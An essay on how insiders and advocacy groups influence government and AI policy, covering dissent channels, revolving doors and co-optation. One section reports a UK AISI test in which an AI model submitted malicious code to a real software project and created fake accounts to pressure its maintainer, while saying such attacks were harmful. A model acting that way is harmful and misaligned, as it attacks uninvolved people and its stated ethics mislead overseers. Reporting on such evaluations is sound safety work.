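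Banaszak's *The Women's Movement Inside and Outside the State* draws on interviews with 40 feminists who held senior federal jobs between the Kennedy and Clinton administrations. In December 1967 the *Washington Post* printed a photograph of Mary Eastwood picketing the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which allowed employers to advertise jobs separately for men and women. The caption didn't mention that she and many of the other protesters worked for the government. Some officials helped organise the picket but stayed away because they feared their supervisors.

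These women did much of their work out of sight. According to *The Unobtrusive Action of Femocrats* (Bereni, 2011), they were crucial to the early growth of the National Organization for Women and discreetly supported the first sex discrimination cases brought to the commission. The political scientist Freeman thinks they could write so many new laws and regulations in the early 1970s because outside campaigners had created a visible demand for them.

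The two histories suggest that activists inside government do best when:

- they already know each other before an opportunity comes, as the feminist officials did from professional associations and a presidential commission,
- a law already on the books gives them something to enforce,
- they have skills their department needs, such as legal drafting,
- they have access to the people and resources behind a decision,
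- people outside are demanding action when the proposal reaches somebody senior.

Both histories are about movements that achieved a lot, and Banaszak relied partly on participants' own memories, so they may overstate what insiders can do. They are still evidence against the assumption that a government job makes people moderate. About a third of the women Banaszak interviewed said they wanted radical change.

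Under President Reagan's hostile administration, some of these officials shelved their most controversial aims and worked on subjects their political superiors watched less closely. Bereni reports that some also gave feminist organisations arguments for defeating policies the officials were supposed to defend. That is hard to reconcile with impartial service. An AI official who secretly briefed campaigners against a minister's bill would be doing the same and, if discovered, would make colleagues' honest advice look suspect.

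Bereni thinks Banaszak pays too little attention to agencies as opposed to individuals. Bereni and Revillard (2018) use the French case to argue that a women's rights agency can itself carry on a protest and teach it to new staff. An AI security institute might similarly keep people working on loss of control over AI through years when ministers have lost interest.

### Dissent at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

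Some agencies have formal procedures for employees who disagree with a decision. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has two. An employee can file a "non-concurrence" against a draft before a manager signs it, or a "differing professional opinion" against a position the agency has already adopted. Differing professional opinions go to a review panel, which can include someone the employee nominated. A senior manager then decides the case, and the employee can appeal.

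Staff rarely use either. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) puts the total at about ten or fewer cases a year, out of thousands of decisions.

Some dissents have worked. The NRC (2002) reviewed 47 cases filed since 1994 and recommended special awards for two employees whose dissents had changed and improved regulatory decisions. The success rate was therefore at least 4 percent, and it may have been higher because the agency had already rewarded six other employees. The NRC (2006) described the first two cases closed under a revised programme, both of which led to better procedures. In one, the panel rejected the employee's main complaint, about a safety analysis at the Oconee plant, but still recommended re-examining the problem during an inspection.

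People who file these opinions report different experiences. The NRC (2014) surveyed the 12 filers who still worked there, and seven of the nine who replied said the process had added value to the decision. The survey excluded former employees, including any who had left in disgust. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) describes much worse results from a survey of staff who had submitted formal objections. A quarter reported verbal abuse from supervisors or colleagues, and only 32 percent thought the agency had fully considered their views.

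The agency's own study of reprisals, released as NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), concluded that fear of reprisal might be silencing staff, but that the data did not show widespread reprisals. Lochbaum (2018), then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, draws a harsher conclusion from the same study in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*. Only 68 percent of employees had said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation, and Lochbaum points out that the NRC has intervened at nuclear plants where such fear was less widespread.

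A regulator can reject an employee's safety objection even when its own review supports much of it, as a 2017 case shows. After an emergency diesel generator exploded at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) let the reactor run for up to 62 days with only one such generator, although its licence allowed only ten days. Troy Pruett, a senior NRC manager, objected that this broke the agency's own rules and practices. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) lists 18 observations by the review panel, many of which supported Pruett. For instance, NRC guidance barred staff from considering requests for more than 14 days, and the agency had cited that guidance when it refused a similar request from another plant. Management had chosen three of the panel's four members, and a majority of the panel still backed the approval.

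In March 2026 the NRC cut its target for settling a differing professional opinion to 11 to 21 business days, down from a target of 135 that it often missed. Congress and President Trump had pressed it to become more efficient. Staff assigned to a dissent now work on nothing else until they finish, which should help them meet the new target. But the agency also screens each case for its importance to safety, which is often what the employee and the manager disagree about. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018) had found the same tension, with employees who filed dissents mostly worried about whether the process worked and managers who decided them mostly worried about how long it took.

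### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, after about 250 employees signed a statement against the bombing of Cambodia. Staff can use it to send a confidential message about foreign policy to the secretary of state's office. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"*, the policy planning staff must send a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days.

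The Foreign Service Journal (2023) counts 404 messages in the department's retired files, almost nine a year. Use of the channel has depended heavily on who was president. The Foreign Service Journal (2011) gives 75 messages for the four Carter years, about 19 a year, and 84 for the twelve years of Reagan and the first President Bush, or 7 a year. Kai Bird reported for the Alicia Patterson Foundation in the early Reagan years that many officers openly said they were afraid to use the channel.

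Kopp, a retired diplomat, thinks only a handful of messages sent through the State Department's Dissent Channel have affected policy. The first message sent through it came from the American consulate in Dacca, where staff protested against US silence over Pakistan's killing of Bengalis. It did not change policy, and the department recalled the consul general, Archer Blood, who had endorsed it. Kopp quotes the historian Hannah Gurman, who argues that the channel let the department officially encourage dissent while making its staff less likely to protest publicly.

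Defenders of the channel reply that its influence is slower and harder to see. The Foreign Service Journal argues that messages have prompted policy reviews and, years later, changed how leaders thought about a problem. Outsiders can't check most of this because the messages are secret. Just Security's *Congress Can Investigate the Afghanistan Withdrawal Without Compromising a Vital Dissent Channel* cites a 1992 message on Bosnia that anticipated the stronger policy that later helped end the war. But it also cites diplomats who opposed a visa for the Irish republican leader Gerry Adams in 1994, which became an early step towards peace.

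*Stifling Dissent*, a report by the watchdog group POGO, reviewed official channels for dissent at six agencies and found few public success stories. Nick Schwellenbach, who co-wrote it, told Federal News Network that dissent sometimes changes policy, but mostly when officials go to the press or Congress.

Going public has its own risks. In January 2017 about 1,000 employees reportedly signed a message against President Trump's travel ban, and it leaked before they delivered it. The White House spokesman said they should "get with the program" or go. Dissenters may now have less protection if the department removes them. Heckman (2026), in *State Department appeals board, now with limited authority, gains new members*, reports that the administration has restricted the board's power to challenge removals, arguing that the secretary has the final say.

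### David Graham and Vioxx

David Graham, a drug safety scientist at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had strong evidence that the painkiller Vioxx was dangerous but little power to act on it. Graham and colleagues analysed the records of about 1.4 million patients and found that those taking high doses of Vioxx had more than three times the risk of serious heart disease of those taking a rival drug. Before Graham presented the results in August 2004, FDA managers pressed for softer conclusions. Vioxx's maker, Merck, withdrew the drug that September because of its own clinical trial, not Graham's study.

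In November Graham told a Senate committee that Vioxx had caused an estimated 88,000 to 139,000 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States, and that the country was "virtually defenseless" against another such drug. FDA leaders disputed this. Graham's office could only advise on drugs already on the market. The office that had approved them had the main say over what to do, and to act on a warning its staff had to admit that their own approval might have been a mistake.

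The testimony probably had more effect than the internal warning. The FDA announced a formal process for settling scientific disagreements the same month, and in 2007 Congress gave the agency power to order new safety studies and label changes. The withdrawal of a drug taken by millions of people had also made reform much easier to pass.

### Why some procedures change decisions

These cases suggest that timing matters. A manager receives a non-concurrence before signing, when it is still easy to change course, whereas a differing professional opinion comes after the decision, so the agency has to admit an error to accept it.

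Who judges the dispute also matters, because a reviewer from outside the office that made the decision has less reason to defend it. At Palo Verde and at the FDA, the people with the final say belonged to the office that had made the disputed decision.

Requiring officials to explain their decisions also helps. Harrison notes that an FDA decision-maker who rejects the recommendation in a formal dispute must explain why in a memo. The NRC publishes summaries of its decisions, so critics could compare the panel's 18 observations on Palo Verde with the agency's decision. State Department dissenters get a reply, but the public usually can't see it.

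Nobody has tested these features separately, and the agencies face different questions. Engineers can often establish whether a safety analysis left something out, but whether to ban travellers from a country is a political choice. A dissent procedure that regularly overruled ministers on such choices would be undemocratic. AI agencies deal with both kinds of question. An evaluator who thinks a test was too easy should be able to get an independent ruling, but one who thinks the government should halt AI development can only advise.

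An AI security institute could adopt the useful parts without much extra work. Before a test report goes out, any evaluator who disagrees with it could write a page explaining why. Someone from another team would answer within five working days, and the institute would mention any remaining disagreement in the report. Speed is essential. The NRC's old target was 135 business days (27 weeks), and OpenAI went from testing GPT-6 Astra to releasing GPT-6.2 Astra in less time than that.

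### How the main AI bodies compare

| | UK AISI | CAISI (United States) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal powers | None over developers | None of its own, though its parent, the Commerce Department, controls exports | Can demand information and evaluate models; the Commission can order changes and impose fines |
| Access to models | By agreement | Mostly by agreement | By agreement or, since August 2026, by legal demand |
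| Freedom to publish | Publishes often, within security and confidentiality limits | Has published critical tests of Chinese models | Must protect companies' trade secrets |
| Exposure to political change | High: ministers set its remit | High: the commerce secretary sets its remit | The law is durable, but enforcement depends on political will |

In 2025, the British and US governments each dropped "safety" from the name of their AI testing institute and put more emphasis on national security. Officials who want to keep working on loss of control therefore have good reason to explain how it affects national security.

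The AI Office looks by far the strongest on paper. But as Charbel points out, its powers depend on officials being willing to issue fines, even during a geopolitical crisis. The Act also doesn't cover military uses. UK AISI, by contrast, cannot compel a developer to act, but it has considerable freedom to embarrass one.

### Influence through publication

UK AISI used that freedom in October 2026, when it published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, about one of its own tests. In July it had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 internet access with the model's cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported no resulting harm.

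Its researchers then replayed the scenario and found that telling the model the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not reduce the rate of attacks. When asked separately, though, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. For anyone writing safety rules, this suggests that a model's answers about ethics are weak evidence of how it will act. Anthropic published its own assessment and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". An institute that admits its own part in an incident is also better placed to ask companies to do the same.

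On 1 December the institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Zero Energy is a simulated company network, and both OpenAI models took it over without human help in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The institute disclosed that the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start, all of which made the takeover easier. It concluded that the result supported OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating for both models. The report would make it harder for OpenAI to lower that rating quietly. But OpenAI had already released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the public could not use the report to question its release.

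Neither report forced anyone to act, and UK AISI needs the developers it criticises to give it access to their next models. Its officials therefore have to judge how much embarrassment a company will tolerate. Agreeing in writing on publication before testing starts would reduce the temptation to soften a result.

The United States has more power over releases and has explained much less about how it uses that power. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government could see leading models up to 30 days before release. That same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice. In November The Information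 reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

Some secrecy is reasonable, since published test questions could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass. But the government could publish who makes the decision, what kinds of risk they consider and how a company can appeal. Without this information, a worried official has no public standard to cite when a superior wants to approve a model without proper scrutiny, and outsiders can't tell whether the government treats companies equally.

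### The dispute over the Horizon fellows

Officials' influence is also controversial because of who pays them. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* described the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that funded AI specialists to work in federal agencies and congressional offices. Much of its money came from the foundation Open Philanthropy, which was financed largely by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and was also a major funder of AI safety research.

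Critics told Politico that the fellows and their allies were directing attention towards speculative catastrophes and away from present harms such as biased algorithms. They also feared that licensing rules would protect the leading developers from competition. Open Philanthropy had connections to those developers. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

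Horizon replied that it had no policy agenda and did not choose fellows for their views on long-term risk. Fellows also answer to the offices that host them. Outside money has long funded such posts in Washington. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has placed scientists in Congress since 1973. That December, Politico reported that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other technology companies were helping to fund AAAS's own AI fellows in the Senate.

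Politico established where the money came from, but not that any fellow had changed a policy on a funder's instructions. Funders may not need to give instructions, however. A fellowship funded by a safety foundation probably attracts people who already worry about catastrophic risk, and an overworked congressional office may rely on its only AI specialist. A fellow whose salary comes from Microsoft may influence policy in the same way, without being instructed.

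### Industry's revolving door

Officials who come from industry, or hope to go there, often have a more direct financial interest. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But the prospect of a private job can also make officials stricter. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan and colleagues, 2015) found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later left for private practice had generally been tougher enforcers, perhaps because toughness showed off their skill.

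AI agencies can't avoid conflicts of interest by refusing to hire from companies, because many of the people who understand frontier models work there. Safety-minded officials can have these conflicts too. An evaluator at UK AISI, for example, may hope to join Anthropic's safety team and so have a reason to go easy on the company.

The following rules would deal with most of these conflicts, whether the money comes from a developer or a safety charity:

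- Publish who pays each official or fellow, including any outside salary and major grants from the past few years.
- Require staff to sell shares in AI companies before they start, and keep anyone with shares they can't yet sell away from decisions about that company.
- Keep new staff off cases involving a former employer or funder for at least a year.
- Take an official off a company's cases as soon as they start discussing a job there.
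- Have an ethics officer outside the team decide on exceptions, and publish them with reasons.

Having an opinion about AI risk is not a conflict of interest. An official who has written that AI might cause a catastrophe, or that such fears are exaggerated, can still judge a test fairly. But officials should step aside if they have publicly prejudged the particular case, for example by declaring, before seeing a model's test results, that it must never be released.

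At a small institute, recusal may make an assessment worse if, for example, the only two people who understand how a model was trained both used to work for its developer. They could instead leave the decision to someone else and answer technical questions in writing, so that a later reviewer can see what they contributed.

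## Testing for influence and co-optation

Disclosure and recusal rules can stop money from distorting an official's judgment. They help less with an advocate who has no financial conflict but has slowly come to care more about being invited to meetings than about what the meetings achieve. That advocate may sincerely report success, because meetings are much easier to count than changed decisions.

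### Acceptance and new advantages

The sociologist William Gamson kept access and results apart in *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), which follows 53 American groups that challenged people in power between 1800 and 1945. A group won acceptance if its opponents came to treat it as a legitimate voice for the people it represented. It won new advantages if those people got what it was seeking. Together the two measures give four possible outcomes:

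| | New advantages | No new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Full response (20 groups) | Co-optation (5 groups) |
| Not accepted | Preemption (6 groups) | Collapse (22 groups) |

A co-opted group gets a seat but nothing for its supporters. In preemption, the institution grants what a group wants while refusing to deal with it, as an AI company would if it adopted a watchdog's proposal but never answered its letters. In all, 49 percent of the groups won new advantages, which *What Works?* (Fuller, 2005) describes as most or all of what they had sought.

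Co-optation was rare in this sample. Of the 25 accepted groups, 20 also won new advantages (80 percent), compared with 6 of the other 28 (21 percent). This is weak evidence that getting a seat helps, because opponents often accept a group that is already strong enough to force concessions. The sample also included many trade unions, which can win recognition and a pay rise in the same negotiation. An AI safety charity on an advisory board lacks the bargaining power that unions get from strikes.

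Gamson found that groups did better if they had a single demand, a centralised organisation and no internal factions. The main criticism of his method is that it mostly compared one characteristic with success at a time, so it could not separate the effects of a group's choices from those of its circumstances. *The outcomes of social movements* (Giugni, 1994) reviews several later analyses of the same data. Most used better statistics and broadly agreed with Gamson, but Jack Goldstone found that organisation and tactics had no effect, and that groups tended to succeed during national crises. If Goldstone is right, whichever AI safety groups have a proposal ready when an event like the Hugging Face hack happens may succeed because of the event, and each will attribute its success to its own methods.

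Gamson's second measure can also mislead in both directions, as *The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (Amenta, Caren and colleagues, 2010) explains. Asian Americans, Latinos and American Indians benefited from US Labor Department affirmative action rules that the organisations representing them had done little to secure. White ethnic groups lobbied for the same benefits and failed. A group can also miss its goal and still have influence. The Townsend Plan, a 1930s movement, never won the $200 monthly pension it demanded for older Americans, but legislators it had endorsed significantly increased spending on old-age programmes.

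### Three ways to measure influence

The simplest test of influence is to compare a group's requests with the final text. Anyone can repeat the comparison, and it works across many decisions. But it measures agreement, which may have other causes. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, points out that public opinion may have produced the result, and that a group that appears to have lost may have prevented something worse.

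*Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) shows that assessments of lobbying success also depend on whether they account for the reversion point, which is what would apply if no decision were reached. SB 53 looks like a defeat for safety advocates when compared with the stricter SB 1047, but like a gain when compared with having no state law on frontier AI.

Tracing the decision takes more work, because an investigator must collect drafts, letters and minutes, interview the people involved, and try to connect a request to a change step by step. Dates are especially useful. *The Outcomes of Social Movements*, a textbook chapter, notes that three-quarters of the rise in Black voter turnout in the American South during the civil rights movement came before the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965. Those laws can't explain the earlier rise, which makes it more plausible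 that the movement itself contributed.

Tracing is limited because the record nearly always has gaps, and the people who could fill them are unreliable. Lobbyists exaggerate their influence to impress their members, or play it down to avoid provoking opponents, while officials like to claim that nobody influenced them. Dür found that campaign groups and business lobbyists in European trade policy each complained about the other's power. An institution may also adjust a proposal because it expects a powerful group to object, in which case there is no meeting or letter to find.

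The most important question is what would have happened without the advocacy. This can't be observed, so it has to be inferred from comparisons. *How Social Movements Matter* (Giugni 2016, first published 1999) recommends studying what other actors were doing at the time, comparing similar campaigns in different places, and including campaigns that failed. An AI safety group could check whether a state without a similar campaign passed a similar law, or whether the clauses it didn't lobby on changed as much as those it did. The weakness of these comparisons is that the states or clauses always differ in other ways besides the lobbying.

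The question gets harder when many groups want the same thing. The Center for High Impact Philanthropy's *Whose Impact Is It, Anyway?* imagines several organisations campaigning for women's right to own land. If the bill passes, hardly any of them can claim it as their own achievement. If three groups ask for a clause and any one of them would have been enough, removing a single group wouldn't change the outcome, so none of them made a difference alone, although together they did. The reverse happens when two efforts are both necessary. A colleague of Charbel at CeSIA suggested that outside pressure had created the conditions in which insiders could succeed. Charbel partly agreed, saying that English-language press coverage had created many opportunities, but that someone still had to act on them.

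Some evaluators therefore ask whether an organisation contributed to a change, instead of whether it deserves sole credit. A post from the American Evaluation Association (2026) describes tracking where an organisation's language appears, who uses it and what they do differently as a result. A claim of contribution is more realistic for a small group, but it is also harder to disprove. Two organisations may use the same phrase because both copied it from a third.

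Small groups should be especially careful about judging their own chances by the success of famous movements. Amenta and colleagues reviewed journal articles covering 54 cases of movements trying to influence the state. For the three most prominent movements (labour, Black civil rights and feminism), only 3 of 24 analyses found weak or no influence, while 13 of 30 analyses of other movements found weak, no or negative influence.

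### When six successes are at most one

Suppose an AI safety group sends a ministry ten requests about a draft code for AI developers. The final code contains six of them, and the group's annual report gives a success rate of 60 percent.

Someone then checks the first draft, which the ministry had finished before it heard from the group, and finds that five of the six adopted requests were already there. The group can therefore claim to have added at most one. Of the five requests that needed a change to the draft, it got one, or 20 percent.

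A rule that a safety group asked for may still have been adopted because of someone else. Suppose a new rule requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, as the group proposed. The consultation record shows that an insurers' association asked for the same deadline, and an official recalls that the insurers' letter settled the matter. If the ministry copied the safety group's definition of a serious incident, the group can reasonably claim credit for the definition but not the deadline.

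The count could also be too low, because the group may have shaped the first draft through an earlier conversation or supplied the evidence that stopped the industry from deleting one of the five clauses. A dated memo or an industry submission asking for the deletion would support a claim of such influence. Without that kind of evidence, the group should leave the claim out.

A group with twenty small edits to propose could submit ten chosen at random and see how many of the other ten appeared anyway. If the ministry adopted four of the submitted edits and three of the rest, lobbying probably achieved little, although with so few edits chance could easily hide a real effect. Because the experiment means withholding half the edits, it is unsuitable for requests that matter.

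### How co-optation develops

The classic study of co-optation is Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) was a federal agency created in 1933 to build dams and supply electricity in one of the poorest parts of the United States. It promised to work through local institutions, and it let the state agricultural colleges run much of its farm programme. The colleges were close to the American Farm Bureau Federation, which mainly represented better-off farmers.

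The alliance protected the TVA from local opposition but changed what the TVA did. Its farm programme neglected tenant farmers and Black farmers. The TVA also sided with the Farm Bureau against other federal agencies and gave up much of its plan to keep the land around its reservoirs in public ownership.

Selznick used "co-optation" more broadly than Gamson did, to cover any case where an organisation brings outsiders into its leadership or policymaking to protect itself. The colleges gained real power because the TVA needed their support. Local farmers' associations mostly got a formal role. They helped with administration and made the programme look democratic, while others kept control. An AI safety group that joins a company's panel can ask what the company would lose if the group left. If the company would lose only some good publicity, the group is in the same position as the farmers'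 associations.

Later scholars have questioned parts of this account. *Power Plays*, a historical reanalysis of the TVA's early years, puts more emphasis on conflicts within the New Deal and on ruthless domination. But Selznick's main idea has lasted. According to *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021), his book inspired researchers to study organisations as places where interest groups struggle for power.

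Co-optation can also happen gradually, without anyone planning it. *A Stage Model of Social Movement Co-optation* (Coy and Hedeen, 2005) traces it through four stages in American community mediation. The movement began in the late 1970s, when volunteers who considered the courts slow, expensive and unresponsive offered to settle neighbours' disputes outside them, and wanted communities to control how they resolved conflicts. Roughly, the courts began to work with the mediators, adopted their language and techniques, absorbed their programmes while changing the goals, and then regulated what remained. Courts could send mediators a steady supply of cases and money, so each step looked like progress to a programme short of both. By the end, a court might value mediation mainly for clearing its backlog.

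A similar sequence could happen in AI. A developer invites a safety group to discuss independent audits, then starts calling reviews it controls "independent audits." It hires two of the group's staff to run them, and an industry body later writes the reviews into a standard. The industry has then adopted the group's idea in name, but no independent audits take place.

### Signs that a group is losing its independence

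Four changes can serve as warnings before a group reaches that point. Each also has an innocent explanation, so the group needs to record enough detail to tell which explanation is correct.

| Sign | What to record | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Softer requests | Every version of each request, with the reason for the change | The group learned that the original was unworkable |
| Withheld criticism | Each criticism it decided not to publish, and why | The evidence was weak, or the company needed time to fix a flaw |
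| Money from the target | The amount, its share of the budget, and who can end it | The payment covers costs and comes with no conditions |
| Consultation after the decision | The date of each meeting and of the decision it concerned | Officials wanted help putting the decision into practice |

The reason a group gives for softening a request is often the best evidence of whether it has been co-opted. "An engineer showed us that the test can't detect this" is a reason to change the request, but "They won't invite us back" is at most a reason to change how the group presents it. If the second kind of reason keeps appearing in the notes, the group is weakening its requests to keep its access.

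Withheld criticism is harder to notice because it leaves no published record. A simple test is whether the group would have published the same finding about a company it had no relationship with. Safety staff inside a developer face a related problem, since their presence can reassure the public whether or not they change anything.

Funding gives a funder the most influence when the group would close without it. Losing a grant that makes up 5 percent of the budget is an inconvenience, but a funder that provides 60 percent can effectively veto the group's decisions, and may never have to threaten to withdraw the money. Access can create the same dependence without any payment, as it does for evaluators who need a developer's permission to examine its next model.

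Late consultation is the easiest sign of co-optation to check. If a company met with a group eight times last year, and seven of those meetings came after the company had made the decision being discussed, the group is mostly helping to explain decisions. The group should ask for earlier meetings before it asks for more.

### Whether moderation improves judgment

AI safety researchers disagree about whether working as a moderate makes people think more clearly. Moderates who ask developers for small changes spend much of their time with people who understand the technology and will spot a bad argument. Campaigners who address the public hear fewer informed objections and may attract more support with a simple, confident claim than with an accurate one.

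But people at a developer are not neutral critics of a safeguard. They know a lot about what it would cost their company, and they have reasons to find arguments against it persuasive. An advocate who needs their goodwill may learn to avoid conclusions they dislike and come to see this as maturity.

Part of the disagreement comes from using "moderate" to describe both the policies people want and how cautiously they hold their beliefs. A person can want a drastic policy and still be cautious about their own beliefs. A PauseAI supporter, for example, might be able to explain Anthropic's case for building frontier models in terms its staff would accept, while someone who asks only for a minor reporting rule might never consider that it could be useless. An advocate could also seek drastic change without a mass audience, by trying to persuade a developer's leaders that their whole strategy is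 wrong.

*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a review of experiments by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, found that people who expect to justify themselves to an audience whose views they know tend to shift towards those views. People think more self-critically if they learn, before making up their minds, that they will answer to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and whose views they don't know. A developer's staff are well informed, but an advocate usually knows what they want to hear. A public campaigner has the same problem with supporters. Both the advocate and the campaigner would probably think better if they also had to answer to an expert with no stake in the result.

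This is more urgent when the work is confidential, because critics never see it. The critic from French AI policy who replied to Charbel warned that, with "no correction loop", one group's poor memo could make officials wary of every AI safety group, and the other groups would never learn why. Publishing everything would end the confidential relationship, but a group can let a trusted outsider read its work.

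The outside reviewer can read a random sample of the memos. If a group sends 40 private memos a year and four contain a serious mistake, a reviewer who reads eight chosen at random has about a 61 percent chance of finding at least one of the four. The group also doesn't know which memos the reviewer will pick, so it has a reason to be careful with all of them.

### Rules to fix in advance

A group finds it hard to decide whether to leave while its meetings are friendly and another is already scheduled. Each month there is some reason to wait, and the longer the group waits, the more it seems to lose by leaving. It can reduce this pressure by writing its rules for leaving before it accepts a seat.

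Suppose a group joins a developer's advisory panel in January. Its main aim is to get the company to let outside evaluators publish a list of the access requests it refuses. Its rules might be:

- Deadline: the company has until 30 June to put this right in its published safety framework.
- Minimum concession: evaluators must at least be able to publish the number and subject of refused requests. A promise to consider the idea doesn't count.
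- Public record: the group publishes the date and subject of every meeting each quarter, and its full request when the deadline passes.
- Outside review: a named expert with no money from the company, and no wish to work there, reads a sample of the group's memos and decides whether the company has met the minimum.
- Exit: the reviewer can extend the deadline once, by four weeks, with written reasons. After that the group resigns and explains why. It leaves at once if the company misrepresents its views or asks it to hide a safety finding.

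The group should show the company these rules before joining. This is fairer than a surprise resignation, and it also tests the offer, because a company that won't let an adviser explain a resignation probably wants the adviser for appearances rather than advice.

Fixed rules have drawbacks. A company may treat the minimum as the most it needs to give, or may resent the deadline and withdraw the invitation. The rules may also force a group out just before a breakthrough, so the reviewer needs some discretion. But if the group holds that discretion itself, it will probably approve every extension it wants.

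The group can go public without revealing secrets by publishing what it asked for and saying that it didn't get it. Employees and officials have less freedom to do this because of their legal duties, so their exit rule may be to make a protected report, file a formal dissent or resign quietly. An organisation that leaves a company's panel can also keep talking to the company, provided the organisation's public account is accurate.

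### ACT UP and the drug-trial committees

The AIDS activists of the late 1980s are a good test of these ideas because they combined disruptive protest with detailed committee work. ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, began in New York in March 1987, when people with AIDS had very few treatments and many could not get into trials of new ones. In October 1988, more than a thousand protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters.

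Meanwhile ACT UP's Treatment and Data Committee was studying how drug trials worked. Iris Long, a chemist, taught other members the science, and they wrote their own proposals for reform. One, the "parallel track", would give patients who couldn't join a drug's trial access to the drug while the trial was still running. Anthony Fauci, who led the government's AIDS research, endorsed the idea in June 1989, and patients began receiving the drug ddI this way that autumn.

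Activists also wanted a say in the trials themselves. In May 1990 ACT UP protested at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), demanding among other things a place in the AIDS Clinical Trials Group, the network that ran the government's trials. Patient representatives soon had voting seats on the group's committees, where they could argue about who was eligible for a trial and which other medicines participants could take during it.

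In Gamson's terms, the activists won both acceptance and new advantages. The test with the first draft still matters, though, because the FDA published rules for faster approval of drugs for life-threatening illnesses only ten days after the 1988 protest. It must have been writing them already, and the Reagan administration had its own reasons to want quicker approvals. The activists have a much stronger claim to the parallel track, because they had proposed it in detail before Fauci endorsed it.

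Access then helped to split the movement. Members of the treatment committee were spending more and more time with scientists, and many were white, well-educated men. Others in the movement thought the committee had grown too close to officials and was neglecting women, people of colour and problems that drugs alone wouldn't solve. In 1991 some activists proposed a six-month moratorium on meetings with government health officials. Supporters of the meetings replied that people were dying and the meetings were producing results.

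In January 1992 a group from ACT UP's treatment committee left to form the Treatment Action Group (TAG), which chose its own members. This let TAG work faster and specialise. It published a long critique of AIDS research at the NIH that year, and in 1993 Congress strengthened the office that coordinated the research. But TAG's members no longer had to defend their work at ACT UP's open weekly meetings, where people who distrusted officials could question them.

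ACT UP's remaining members also kept winning. Women in the movement had campaigned for years, with protests and a lawsuit, against an official definition of AIDS that left out illnesses common among women with HIV. In January 1993 the government widened the definition to include invasive cervical cancer, among other conditions. After the split, activists therefore continued both to pressure officials and to work with them, but in separate organisations that trusted each other less.

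A later dispute shows how hard it can be to tell co-optation from learning. In 1993 a large European trial found that taking AZT early did not help people live longer. The following year TAG urged the FDA not to rush the approval of another drug, saquinavir, before a bigger trial had shown whether it worked. Activists who had fought for faster access saw this as a betrayal. But TAG had a reason based on new evidence, and its position was awkward for the manufacturer. A group that had merely adopted the views of the institutions it worked with would have had less reason to annoy a drug company.

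AI safety groups can copy the committee's preparation more easily than its bargaining power. Medical researchers needed patients to join trials, take the drugs as instructed and stay until the end, and patients who thought a trial was unfair could refuse or drop out. A developer can train a model without help from an advocacy group, but it needs its own researchers, who are the closest equivalent to those patients.
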